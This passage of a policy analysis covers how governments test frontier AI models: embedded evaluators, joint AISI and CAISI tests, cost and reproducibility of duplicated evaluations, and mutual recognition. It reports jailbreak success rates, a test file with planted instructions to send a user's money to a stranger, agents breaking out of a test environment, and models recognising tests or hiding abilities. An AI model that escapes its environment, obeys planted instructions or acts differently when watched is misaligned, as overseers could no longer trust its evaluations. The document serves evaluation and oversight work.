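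She is right that more testers can't settle which error is worse. But the objection is weaker against an institute that designs its own tests, as AISI does, because it can choose different rules and explain why. An independent team might score refusals as failures, run the test again on a version of Astra without refusal training, and see how far OpenAI's assumption holds.

These arguments support spending on skilled people over equipment. European evaluators who can design a hard test and recognise a bad one would be useful even if the model were hosted in Virginia, and a secure computing centre would need people to run the tests before it was useful at all. The EU may still need some secure machines for work with classified information or for openly released models, whose weights anyone can download and examine.

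### Evaluators inside the developer

In embedded evaluation, testing would take place at the developer. For an extended period, outside evaluators get much the same access as an employee to the company's internal models, systems, documents and staff. The European Commission's AI Office invited experts to send proposals on 27 November 2026 and plans an online workshop on the idea in January 2027.

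An evaluator doing a pre-deployment test might get one checkpoint for three weeks. An embedded evaluator could follow a model for months, read incident records, and ask the engineer who ran a strange test what went wrong. They could also examine models that the company uses internally and never releases, which matters because some of the dangerous events of 2026 happened before or outside any product launch. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July, evaluators waiting for a finished model would have had no chance to notice, but someone with access to the company's monitoring systems might have.

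The Commission can already demand access up to an employee's level under Article 92, but for a particular evaluation. Embedded evaluators would be there before anyone knew there was a problem to investigate. The AI Office has not proposed to make this compulsory. Its call for proposals instead asks how such an arrangement should work:

- **Qualifications:** How should anyone judge evaluators whose best work is under confidentiality agreements? Should there be public grades of evaluator, and should the AI Office award them?
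- **Access:** Should evaluators see training data, internal logs and advance notice of new training methods? Should they stay continuously or return at intervals, and who settles a dispute if they want to widen the investigation?
- **Publication:** What may evaluators publish about their methods, their findings and any access the company refused? When may the company delay or redact a report, and should the report say whether the missing material affects its conclusions?

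The Office also discusses waiting periods between jobs and the rotation of individual evaluators. An evaluator who has shared lunches and chat channels with a development team for a year may find it hard to write that the team's model is unsafe. Rotation reduces this risk, but each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

The Office particularly wants to hear from people who have done embedded evaluations or are about to. They know the practical problems best. But they probably got that experience because a developer gave them access, so they may be more comfortable than others with developers' terms. The Office could usefully also invite researchers who turned down an assignment because the terms were too restrictive.

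Hungary wants to go much further. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The team would join developers during development and testing to assess the risks. If necessary, it could slow down or stop the development of a model it considered dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Developers would have to accept the evaluators, who would be independent and have security clearance in advance, as Calea Europeană reports. Hungary also proposed a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

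Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argues that governments can't leave evaluation to companies' promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in September and called for similar measures again in an essay in late November. Tanács welcomed the similarity but said that governments had to take over such initiatives. He has a point, because a company can dismiss evaluators it invited voluntarily. At the December meeting of digital ministers, the French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said Europe should play an important role in creating a framework and rejected the view that AI safety was other regions' business.

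The power to stop development is the most ambitious part of Hungary's plan and the hardest to put into law. The Commission has no clear power to halt training in California. The EU could perhaps pass a law requiring developers to accept an embedded team before selling in the Union. A developer might accept the team, or it might sell its newest models elsewhere first. Tanács wants an international agreement, but the White House has resisted mandatory testing by its own agencies and seems unlikely to let a European team stop an American project.

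This power could also make the team less useful as evaluators. An engineer who might readily work through a worrying result with a visiting specialist may be more careful about sharing it if the specialist could shut down the project immediately. Hungary could reduce this problem by having the team report what it finds and leaving the Commission to decide what to do.

Evaluators would probably work in San Francisco or connect remotely to test OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and they would work in Paris to test Mistral's. Their nationality could matter more than their location, because under another American export directive like the one of June 2026, a Hungarian evaluator working in Anthropic's office could still be barred from accessing the model.

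## Whether one evaluator's results hold for another

An authority that can't get access to a model, or lacks the staff to test it, could use another evaluator's results. This makes sense only if its own tests would have produced similar results, and there is little public evidence on whether they would. Governments have tested models together since late 2024, but they mostly ran different tests or used the joint work to improve their methods, so they rarely repeated each other's tests.

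### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, when AISI and CAISI both still had "safety" in their names, they tested two models together before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported first on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. The model is long out of date, but the institutes described their work in unusual detail. Each ran its own tests, and they discussed their methods and findings. In the hacking tests below, a model "solved" a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

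| Area | CAISI | AISI | Can the results be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Five sets of questions on practical laboratory research; Sonnet beat human experts on one | Did not publish its results | No |
| Hacking | 40 public challenges called Cybench; Sonnet solved 32.5% | 47 challenges, 32 of them private; Sonnet solved 90% at the easiest level and 36% at the next | Only broadly |
| Software and AI development | Nine machine-learning tasks; Sonnet scored 57%, where 100% is the best human result | Software tasks (66%) and general reasoning (47%) | No |
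| Safeguards | Known attacks, with answers graded from 1 to 5 for helpfulness | Known attacks, with answers graded mainly on whether the model complied | Partly |

The institutes agreed on the broad conclusions. Both found that Sonnet could solve most of the easy hacking challenges but few of the hard ones, that it was not clearly better at hacking than the version it replaced, and that its safeguards were easy to get past.

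AISI and CAISI came closest to repeating an experiment when they tested a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. AISI had developed it for the older Sonnet and shared it with CAISI. Both tried it on harmful requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public collection. AISI found that the new Sonnet complied with 78% of requests on the first attempt and 98% within five. CAISI gave at least half of the answers a 4 or 5 for helpfulness. These findings are consistent, but one can't be converted into the other. For example, CAISI would give a 2 to an answer with only vague guidance, while AISI might have counted it as compliance.

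The second joint test was of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) compared its hacking ability with Sonnet's, and o1 did better in the American tests but worse in the British ones. In US AISI's test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 Cybench challenges and the best earlier models solved 14. In UK AISI's test, o1 solved 79% of the easiest challenges and Sonnet solved 90%.

Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the choice of tasks may also have mattered. Three of the challenges that only o1 solved were about cryptography. Cryptography accounts for 15 of Cybench's 40 challenges, but it is not one of the skills AISI used to classify its own challenges.

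Even the same institute's scores for Sonnet changed between the two reports. Sonnet's average on the machine-learning tasks fell from 57% to 49%. CAISI had raised the message limit from 60 to 100, capped the running time of the model's tools at two hours, doubled the number of attempts, and switched from a pre-release version of Sonnet to the released one. The second average leaves out one of the nine tasks, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the average on the other eight also fell, from about 58% to 49%. Chance or any of the changes could be responsible. Since one institute's score can change by eight points in two months, an eight-point gap between two institutes is weak evidence that they disagree.

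### The network's joint exercises

The international network of institutes has run joint exercises to align its members' methods. In the pilot, between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. NIST lists three public benchmarks for the pilot: GSM8K (school maths), SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) and MMMLU (general knowledge in 14 languages). The institutes knew that some of these were too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but they wanted to practise running the same test together. Their experts therefore met weekly and wrote down the choices they made.

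The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The network concluded from its early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes" (quoted in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*), so it is risky to use foreign results without reading the methods.

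The same nine participants ran the third exercise, which the network announced in July 2025. It tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to complete a task. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), appeared under the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. A model passed if it refused a criminal task or did an innocent one without causing harm. The larger model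 passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. Human annotators decided whether each attempt passed, and two other models graded the same work so that the network could check how reliable automatic grading was.

AISI led the part on hacking and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also records. They tested two openly available models, called E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. All three evaluators began with the same settings: ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same tools. Each then changed different settings to see their effect.

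This design is good for finding out which settings matter but less useful for checking whether three evaluators with the same settings get the same score. AISI's summary does not compare their starting scores. The United States was not a participant in the second or third exercise, but CAISI supplied the version of Cybench that the others used, so the AI Office has already run a hacking test with American code.

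### Prompts, tools and budgets

Elicitation differs because evaluators have different skills and amounts of time, and because some models need more help than others. The early version of o1 often made mistakes when using tools. The institutes rewrote their prompts and added ways for it to recover from errors. Even so, on a set of AISI tasks with deliberately unreliable tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, while o1-preview, an earlier model from the same family, succeeded 73% of the time. The faults in the early version probably explain much of this gap. An evaluator with another month might have reported a very different score.

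Evaluators also differ in how much instruction they give the model. CAISI expanded the instructions for its machine-learning tasks so that models wouldn't waste time working out what to do. AISI deliberately kept its hacking prompts brief, and a prompt might contain little more than the address where a flag was hidden. Both approaches are defensible, but the resulting tests measure different things.

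Evaluators also choose the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more or less random. In the third exercise, a higher temperature made Model E worse and had little effect on Model F, according to Seah and colleagues. UK AISI reverses the two models in its summary, so anyone planning a test from it would adjust the temperature for the wrong model.

Access to one tool can reverse a conclusion. Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when CAISI gave it a Python interpreter (a program that runs code) with biology software, but much worse than the experts without the interpreter. However, Models E and F did about as well on the hacking tasks after losing either Python or the command line, probably because the remaining tool could do much of the same work.

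Tools and test environments can also be faulty. Models E and F ran into bugs in the virtual machine on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. AISI thinks these bugs may have lowered the models' scores, although the models could still have solved the tasks another way. An evaluator whose environment had fewer bugs could report a higher score for the same model.

The effect of a message or token limit depends on the model. Halving CAISI's limit of 100 messages would have lowered Sonnet's Cybench score by less than one percentage point, but o1 kept solving challenges after the other models had mostly stopped making progress. A low limit would therefore have put o1 at an unfair disadvantage. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens hardly helped because it was using them on approaches that didn't work.

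Stronger models can make better use of a large token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, 40 times the network's standard limit. A foreign result from a test with a low token limit may therefore be a good guide to a weak model's abilities but not to a frontier model's.

### Scoring

Two evaluators can reach different conclusions about a model from the same transcripts. In the third exercise, one grading model's grades differed from the human annotators' on 23% of tasks on average, and the other's on 28%. The models' grades were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both grading models classified the request as harmless.

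Human annotators also disagreed. They had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some were quick to mark difficult cases as impossible to assess, while others always chose pass or fail. The network responded by discussing ambiguous tasks and clarifying the criteria, which works better when done before the test.

CAISI's automatic grader for the Sonnet jailbreaks gave the same mark as its staff to 32 of 50 sample answers, and was usually one mark out on the rest. CAISI had adjusted the grader on those same 50 answers, so it would probably match staff marks less often on new ones. The grader was a version of Sonnet without refusal training, which Anthropic has never released. A foreign evaluator could copy CAISI's published grading instructions but could not repeat the grading without Anthropic's help.

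Even the choice of which score to report can change the ranking. On CAISI's machine-learning tasks, o1 and Sonnet had almost the same average score, 48% and 49%. Counting only the best of each model's ten attempts gave o1 81% and Sonnet 73%. The average is a better guide to what a user gets from one attempt, while the best of ten better reflects what a patient attacker can get, provided the attacker can tell which attempt worked.

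Question format also affects scores. CAISI rewrote some of its multiple-choice questions about DNA sequences so that the model had to produce the answer itself. Scores generally fell, partly because o1 gave answers that were slightly off, such as 380 instead of 379. It could probably have picked the correct answer from four options.

### Language

The larger model in the third exercise passed between 33% and 57% of the safety tasks, depending on the language. Results were slightly better in English than in the other languages overall, but not for both models or every kind of risk. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a Hindi result by subtracting a fixed amount from the English one.

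Some of the variation came from the tests themselves. The participants had to translate the tools as well as the tasks, and a name translated in the task but not in the tool could make the agent fail. The grading models' scores differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A low score in Telugu could therefore mean that the model is less safe in Telugu, that the translated tool was broken, or that the grading model scored the answer wrongly.

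The exercise is of limited use to the EU for its own languages, because only two of the nine languages tested, English and French, are official EU languages. Language probably matters less in a hacking test, where the model mostly reads code, than in a test of whether the model can manipulate voters.

### Versions and safeguards

Two evaluators may get different scores because they tested different checkpoints under the same model name. AISI itself got different scores from different checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The institutes knew that the early version of o1 they tested had problems with tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, and they warned that they could make no claims about other versions. To apply their results to the public o1, a foreign authority would have needed to know what OpenAI had changed.

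Safeguards can change test results more than a new checkpoint does. When AISI gave Sonnet a set of harmful agent tasks, the model complied with 13% of them, and with 84% after AISI added a simple jailbreak. A foreign authority that saw only one of these figures would need to know whether the evaluator had used a jailbreak.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently than in real use. In the third exercise, a model agreed to create a false identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. It described the task as a simulation and warned that people should use such exercises responsibly. The participants found at least two such cases for the larger model in English and five for the smaller one.

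In that case the model may have been more willing to do something harmful because it thought nothing was real. A model could also behave better than usual because it thinks someone is watching, or deliberately hide an ability. The direction of the error is therefore unclear. Seven cases are far too few to estimate its size, and an evaluator can count only the models that reveal their suspicions.

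This is a particular problem for accepting foreign results because test environments differ. One evaluator's imitation of the GitHub software platform might seem real to the model, while another's might not support ordinary GitHub commands, as happened in the third exercise. The two evaluators could then get different results from the same model on the same task. If both used the same unconvincing environment, their results could agree but be wrong.

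### What ten runs can show

AISI reported 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts for one checkpoint of Mythos Preview and 6 in 10 for another. If two institutes had instead reported these scores for the same model on the same simulated network, it would be hard to compare the two evaluators.

The two scores, 30% and 60%, have overlapping 95% intervals. The Wilson method, a common way to calculate uncertainty in small samples, gives about 11–60% for 3 successes in 10 and 31–83% for 6 in 10, somewhat narrower than the ranges given earlier.

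Fisher's exact test compares the two scores directly. Between them, the institutes had 9 successes in 20 attempts. If someone divided those 20 attempts at random into two groups of 10, the groups would differ by at least as much as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time, a p-value of 0.37. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance.

Ten runs at each institute are too few to show whether their results match or differ. The data are compatible with a true success rate at the second institute anywhere from about 12 percentage points lower to 60 points higher than at the first. An authority that wants to rely on a foreign score needs evidence that the results match, which is harder to get than a finding of no significant difference.

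If the true rates were 30% and 60%, each institute would need roughly 40 to 50 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At up to 100 million tokens per run, each institute could need 5 billion tokens.

Money is sometimes better spent on testing more tasks than on repeating the same ones. In the network's hacking tests, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. Those tests had 40 and 79 tasks, so after a few attempts the choice of tasks probably mattered more than chance variation between attempts at the same task. A simulated network is a single large task, and repeated runs on it provide little evidence about other networks. An authority that wants to know how well a model attacks companies in general would learn more from ten runs on each of four networks than from 40 runs on one.

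### What a portable report has to record

A report is portable if an evaluator elsewhere can work out what the result means and whether it applies to the model in front of them. The Code of Practice already asks developers for rigorous evaluations and a description of their methods. The causes of divergence suggest a more specific minimum:

- the exact version of the model, the test dates, how the evaluator got access, and which safeguards were on;
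- the number of tasks, their language and difficulty, and whether the model could have seen them in training;
- the prompts, tools and temperature, the limits on tokens, messages and time, and how much work went into elicitation;
- the rule for success, including how the evaluator counted refusals and technical failures;
- the grader's instructions and how often it agreed with people;
- the number of successes and attempts for each task, and how many attempts ended because they reached a limit;
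- faults in the test environment, and any signs that the model recognised the test or held back;
- the changes to the model that would make the result out of date.

Raw counts are especially useful because readers can calculate the uncertainty themselves and catch mistakes. In the o1 report, the institutes gave o1's score on AISI's second level of hacking challenges as 46% in one place and 36% in another. A list of the challenges o1 solved would have shown which was right. CAISI published such a list for Cybench, with the success rate on each challenge.

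AISI could not name its private challenges without revealing something about them, but it could number them and publish the difficulty and result of each. It could also show them to a foreign evaluator in confidence.

Evaluators could also check their methods against each other on a shared set of public tasks, using an openly available model and agreed settings. The network's third exercise already has most of what this requires. If AISI and the AI Office got similar scores on the shared tasks, the AI Office would have more reason to trust AISI's results on tasks it couldn't see. If the scores differed, they could compare transcripts and look for the cause before a new model was waiting for release.

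## What duplicated evaluations cost developers

CAISI, AISI and an EU body may all want to test the same model, and the Code of Practice normally requires its signatories to bring in independent evaluators too. The developer has to support each of these evaluations. A limited search found no published figure for how much it costs a developer to be evaluated in one more jurisdiction, though Commission studies or developers' submissions may contain one. Most published figures are for running the tests, which is probably one of the cheaper parts of an evaluation.

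### What a developer pays once and what it pays again

A developer does some evaluation work once per model and repeats the rest for each authority. The division below is approximate and draws partly on the burdens that Charnock and colleagues describe.

| Cost | Once per model | Again for each authority |
|---|---|---|
| Secure access | Building the test connection and a version without refusal training | Setting up, monitoring and closing accounts |
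| Staff support | Writing instructions and collecting internal test results | Answering questions, fixing faults, discussing findings |
| Computing | Almost nothing | Every test run |
| Legal and reporting work | Recording the developer's own tests | Confidentiality agreements, terms of access, any special report |
| Exposure of weights and secrets | Nothing | Another group of people and computers that could leak |
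| Delay to release | The first test, if the developer waits for it | More time if the authorities test one after another |

Some of the "once" costs return when the developer changes the model, because a new checkpoint may need a new version without refusal training.

Staff time may be harder to find than money. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may have nobody who knows how to set up secure access for outsiders, or the people who do may be too busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, and following common standards so that lawyers don't have to negotiate every agreement from scratch.

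Developers could also have to duplicate their reports. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, imagines a compliance team preparing five different packages because every jurisdiction has its own template. This is an opinion article and does not measure costs. Of the three authorities, only the EU requires such a package today, so the warning is more relevant to a future in which several governments make reports compulsory.

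Delay is also partly the developer's choice. No government test in the three jurisdictions automatically delays a release, although a signatory of the Code must finish its own assessment first. A developer that releases its model while AISI is still testing avoids the delay but loses the chance to fix problems AISI finds before the model is released.

### The published figures

The best-documented costs are for agent tests. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine sets of tasks. They built the shared testing software the paper presents, so they have an interest in showing that it works cheaply. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running every test eight times to measure the agents' reliability would cost about $320,000. The article promotes a common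 format for sharing results, and Hugging Face hosts the collected results.

The larger sum works out to about $36,000 per model. If three authorities each ran the full set on one model, they would spend about $107,000, and sharing the results could save up to two-thirds of that. Even the full amount is very little for a company that, by the same article's estimate, spends $50 million to $100 million on training a frontier model.

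The leaderboard's tasks cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service, but tests for dangerous abilities can cost far more. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network, at up to 100 million tokens each, could use a billion tokens. Hugging Face gives the price of Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, as $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. At those prices, a billion tokens would cost between $15,000 and $75,000. The developer's own cost would presumably be lower, since list prices normally include a profit.

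The cost of one authority's evaluation is also a poor predictor of the cost of another's. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while a different agent using a different model completed 42% for $171. Hugging Face also cites a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the agent's set-up.

The hardest hacking tests can also require buying information about serious software flaws that nobody has published, called zero-days. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a client wanted a test in which models must find such flaws. He would have to buy information about them at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Canal sells evaluations, so he benefits if clients expect them to be expensive. One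 AI developer told him that its model could simply find new flaws on the internet.

If three institutes each bought a separate set of ten flaws for their tests, they would spend $1.5 million to $3 million in total, compared with $500,000 to $1 million for one shared set. The institutes would bear this cost unless they passed it on to developers. Sharing would save a lot of money, but all three organisations would then know about the same ten flaws, which criminals could use.

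Cottier (2025), arguing for early spending on evaluation in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, wrote that thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year. That figure covers evaluation in general, not what a developer spends to support one government's tests. CAISI's $10 million budget doesn't measure that spending either, because it pays for research and other work besides tests.

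### A worked example

If three authorities each tested a model for 20 working days, and two of the developer's staff supported each authority full time, the developer would spend 3 × 20 × 2 = 120 staff-days. These numbers are assumptions, although the Code considers 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations.

If half of each authority's tests were common to all three, one authority could run that half for everyone. The shared tests would take 20 staff-days and the remaining tests 60, so the total would fall to 80.

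| | Staff-days | Working days if authorities test in sequence | Working days if they test in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every authority runs all its tests | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| One authority runs the common half | 80 | 40 | 20 |

If the three authorities test in parallel, having one of them run the common tests for all three doesn't shorten the evaluation, because that authority still needs 20 days. If they divided the common tests equally, each would finish in about 13 days.

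The saving depends on how much the tests overlap. If *s* is the share of testing common to all three authorities and the developer does that share only once, it spends 40 × (3 − 2*s*) staff-days in total. A common share of 20% would reduce the total from 120 staff-days to 104. Setting up access limits the saving, because the developer must do it separately for each authority. If setup takes 10 of the 40 staff-days per authority, doing half of the remaining work once for all three reduces the total to 90 staff-days, rather than the 80 the formula gives for a common share of 50%.

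For a large developer, time to release probably matters more than staff time. At an assumed $2,000 per staff-day, saving 40 staff-days is worth $80,000. If the new model would bring in an extra $1 million per working day, running separate tests in parallel instead of in sequence brings forward $40 million of sales. Waiting would delay some of those sales rather than lose them, so the developer's loss would be less than $40 million, but it would still gain much more from parallel testing than from shared tests.

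Parallel testing is harder to arrange than it looks in the table. Testers told Axios that they often share one connection to the model, with a usage limit. If three institutes use the same quota, their tests slow each other down, and 20 days may not be enough for any of them.

Politics can also force authorities to test one after another. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according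 to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the request had stood, a developer that wanted AISI's findings before release would have had to wait for two governments in turn.

### More evaluators, more possible leaks

Every evaluator adds people, accounts and computers that could leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the security risks into seven categories:

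- someone steals a working copy of the model;
- someone learns enough about how the developer made it to build a similar one;
- someone tampers with the model;
- someone finds a way past its safeguards;
- sensitive material gets out by accident;
- someone steals an evaluator's login details;
- an account stays open after the test has finished.

Every additional evaluator makes accidents, stolen logins and forgotten accounts more likely, even if each one has very little access. The risk of model theft depends more on how deep the access is.

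Google supported the study, and as a developer it has an interest in how strict access rules are. The study also covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, so its risk ratings may not apply to AISI or the AI Office. Government institutes may vet their staff more thoroughly, but a government computer holding the secrets of several AI companies would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

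Hurel and colleagues' most relevant example is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta gave copies to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An evaluator who only sends questions to the developer's server has no weights to leak. If, for illustration, three evaluators each held a copy and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be just under 3%. The risk grows almost in proportion to the number of copies.

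Some evaluators could therefore accept shallower access in return for something else. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of questions it could ask, and the size of the program it used to analyse the answers.

Asking more questions and using a larger program helped more than deeper access in measuring whether small models treated two groups differently. Access to a model's inner layers was decisive in catching a developer passing off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. In detecting lies by four large language models, some access to the models' internals helped a lot, but deeper access added little.

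Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical. They think one kind of access mostly can't replace another because, for example, a hidden backdoor is very hard to find from outside even with full documentation. Both papers can be right, since the value of deeper access depends on what the evaluator is looking for. But Goyal and colleagues' three audits did not cover hacking or biology, so they are weak grounds for refusing an authority deeper access in those areas.

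A developer could reduce its exposure by letting one authority inspect the model's internals while the others only query the model. The others would then have to trust the first authority's findings about the internals, which they couldn't check.

### When a second test is worth its cost

A second evaluator can find vulnerabilities that the first one missed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. If the companies had relied on the American tests alone, they might have released the models without fixing those vulnerabilities.

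The documents don't prove that CAISI found nothing, because it may have reported problems privately or concentrated on other risks. AISI is also much better funded than CAISI and, by Transformer's figures, has more than three times the staff. The British findings therefore support having a well-funded tester as much as having a second one.

Repeating a bad test doesn't reveal what is wrong with it. According to Hugging Face, in a benchmark where agents act as airline customer-service staff, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original tasks. Ten institutes could have run that benchmark and agreed on inflated scores, so someone had to examine the tasks themselves to find the problem.

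The shared software described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cut testing time from weeks to hours and removed common bugs, but any remaining bug would affect everyone who used it. An institute that writes its own tests may therefore catch mistakes that users of shared tests would miss.

A repeated evaluation is useful if it changes something that could have made the first result wrong, such as the prompts, tools, simulated network or language. An identical repeat can also be useful if the first result was very uncertain, as it is after only ten attempts at AISI's simulated network. If three institutes test the same checkpoint on the same thousand multiple-choice questions with the same settings, they will learn almost nothing from the second and third runs.

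Research on running tests with less computing supports this distinction. For HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford, researchers cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. For agent tests, the best reductions are only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Authorities can therefore cut duplicated question sets more safely than duplicated agent tests. They should still be careful, because a regulator needs to know whether a model is dangerous, and a ranking only shows how it compares with its rivals.

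Tests of the same model aren't duplicates if they cover different threats, such as hacking and mass manipulation.

The September request shows the danger of depending on one government. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, explaining that the model was available only to a group of American organisations. Without their own testers, Britain and the EU would depend on CAISI's unpublished findings.

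UK AISI argues that the science improves when more parties attempt rigorous evaluations. It has an interest in having more than one government tester, but its joint exercises with other institutes showed how much small differences in method matter. Miles Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), want private auditors as well, so that oversight doesn't rest entirely on governments' expertise and capacity. This would reduce dependence on any one government but give even more evaluators access to the models.

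### Smaller developers and scarce testers

Large developers already voluntarily let both CAISI and AISI test their models, and Charnock and colleagues take such testing as a sign that the benefits may outweigh the burden. But it is weak evidence about what a smaller company could handle if three authorities each insisted on a full test. The large developers set the terms, and in 2025 they often allowed outside evaluators less than four weeks. Political pressure may also have persuaded some of them to take part.

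Most small developers never train a model large enough to fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk, but those that train one have fewer people to spare than large developers. Shared tests save a large developer some staff time, and they could also shorten the wait for a small one. In the worked example, parallel testing needs six support staff at once. A company with only four can support two authorities at a time, so the third has to wait and the tests take 40 working days. If one authority runs the common half, two people can support it for 20 days while the other two help the remaining authorities for 10 days each, one after the other. All the tests then finish in 20 days instead of 40.

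Smaller developers would also gain the most from a common reporting format and standard agreements, because a small company probably needs nearly as much legal work for each evaluation as a large one.

The authorities are short of testing capacity too. Christoph calls the pool of qualified evaluators thin, and some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. If each of the three authorities in the example uses five testers for its 20 days, together they use 300 tester-days. Running the common half only once would reduce this to 200, and the 100 tester-days saved would be enough for one authority to evaluate another model in full.

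Authorities could also use the time they save to test earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with the wrong aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Testing at that stage would require more visits to the developer and more access to unfinished models. If authorities spent all the saved time this way, developers' costs might not fall.

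## How one jurisdiction could accept another's evaluations

Suppose CAISI has measured how well a new model breaks into computer networks, and the AI Office wants to avoid repeating the work. The Office could use CAISI's test, read its results, or adopt its conclusion. People call all of these "recognition", but they require very different amounts of trust. The table lists five degrees of acceptance and applies each to this example.

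| Degree | What the AI Office would do | What it would need | Does EU law allow it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Run CAISI's test itself | The tasks, code and scoring rules | Yes |
| Shared results | Read CAISI's findings alongside other evidence | A report it may lawfully receive | Yes |
| Reliance | Use the findings instead of repeating the test, but judge the risk itself | Enough detail to check the work | Yes, with limits |
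| Acceptance of a conclusion | Adopt CAISI's view that the risk is low | A common standard, and a way to check on CAISI | No rule provides for it |
| Equivalence | Treat a developer that satisfies American rules as satisfying Article 55 | Rules that demand about as much, and a new legal basis | No |

Mutual recognition is an agreement between authorities to accept each other's evaluations or conclusions in place of their own. An authority can also accept foreign work without such an agreement if its own law allows it.

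### Shared methods and results

Authorities already share methods, as when the AI Office ran a hacking test using CAISI's code. The Code of Practice encourages developers to share theirs too, noting the efficiency of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. It also allows signatories to rely on international standards that cover its requirements. A good standard for hacking tests could save governments a lot of negotiation, but methods are changing faster than standards bodies can write them down.

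The Code also gives foreign institutes a small role in deciding what developers examine. When a developer lists the risks its model might pose, it must consider relevant information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The Code's example is the international network of institutes. If the Office endorsed it, a warning from the network about a new kind of attack could change what a California company must assess under EU rules.

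Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, wants the network to agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then read a report written for Brussels and decide whether the evaluation meets its own threshold. Governments would not have to agree on how safe a model should be, which makes this much easier than full mutual recognition. A common format makes weak tests easier to spot, though it can't improve them.

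Confidentiality is a harder problem. Article 78 of the AI Act governs confidential information that developers send to the AI Office, and it also binds the experts whom the European Commission appoints. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission may not disclose business secrets from formal proceedings unless the Act or the regulation's rules on access to the file allow it. These provisions don't settle whether the Commission may give confidential information to a foreign authority, or on what conditions, so officials planning an exchange would first have to check the wording of Article 78.

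The developer can avoid much of this problem by sending its Model Report directly to AISI or CAISI. The secrets in the report are the developer's own, so the developer can normally choose who sees them, though it may need permission to pass on an outside evaluator's findings. Authorities can also exchange published results and general lessons about testing without revealing anyone's secrets.

### Can an institute's test count under the Code?

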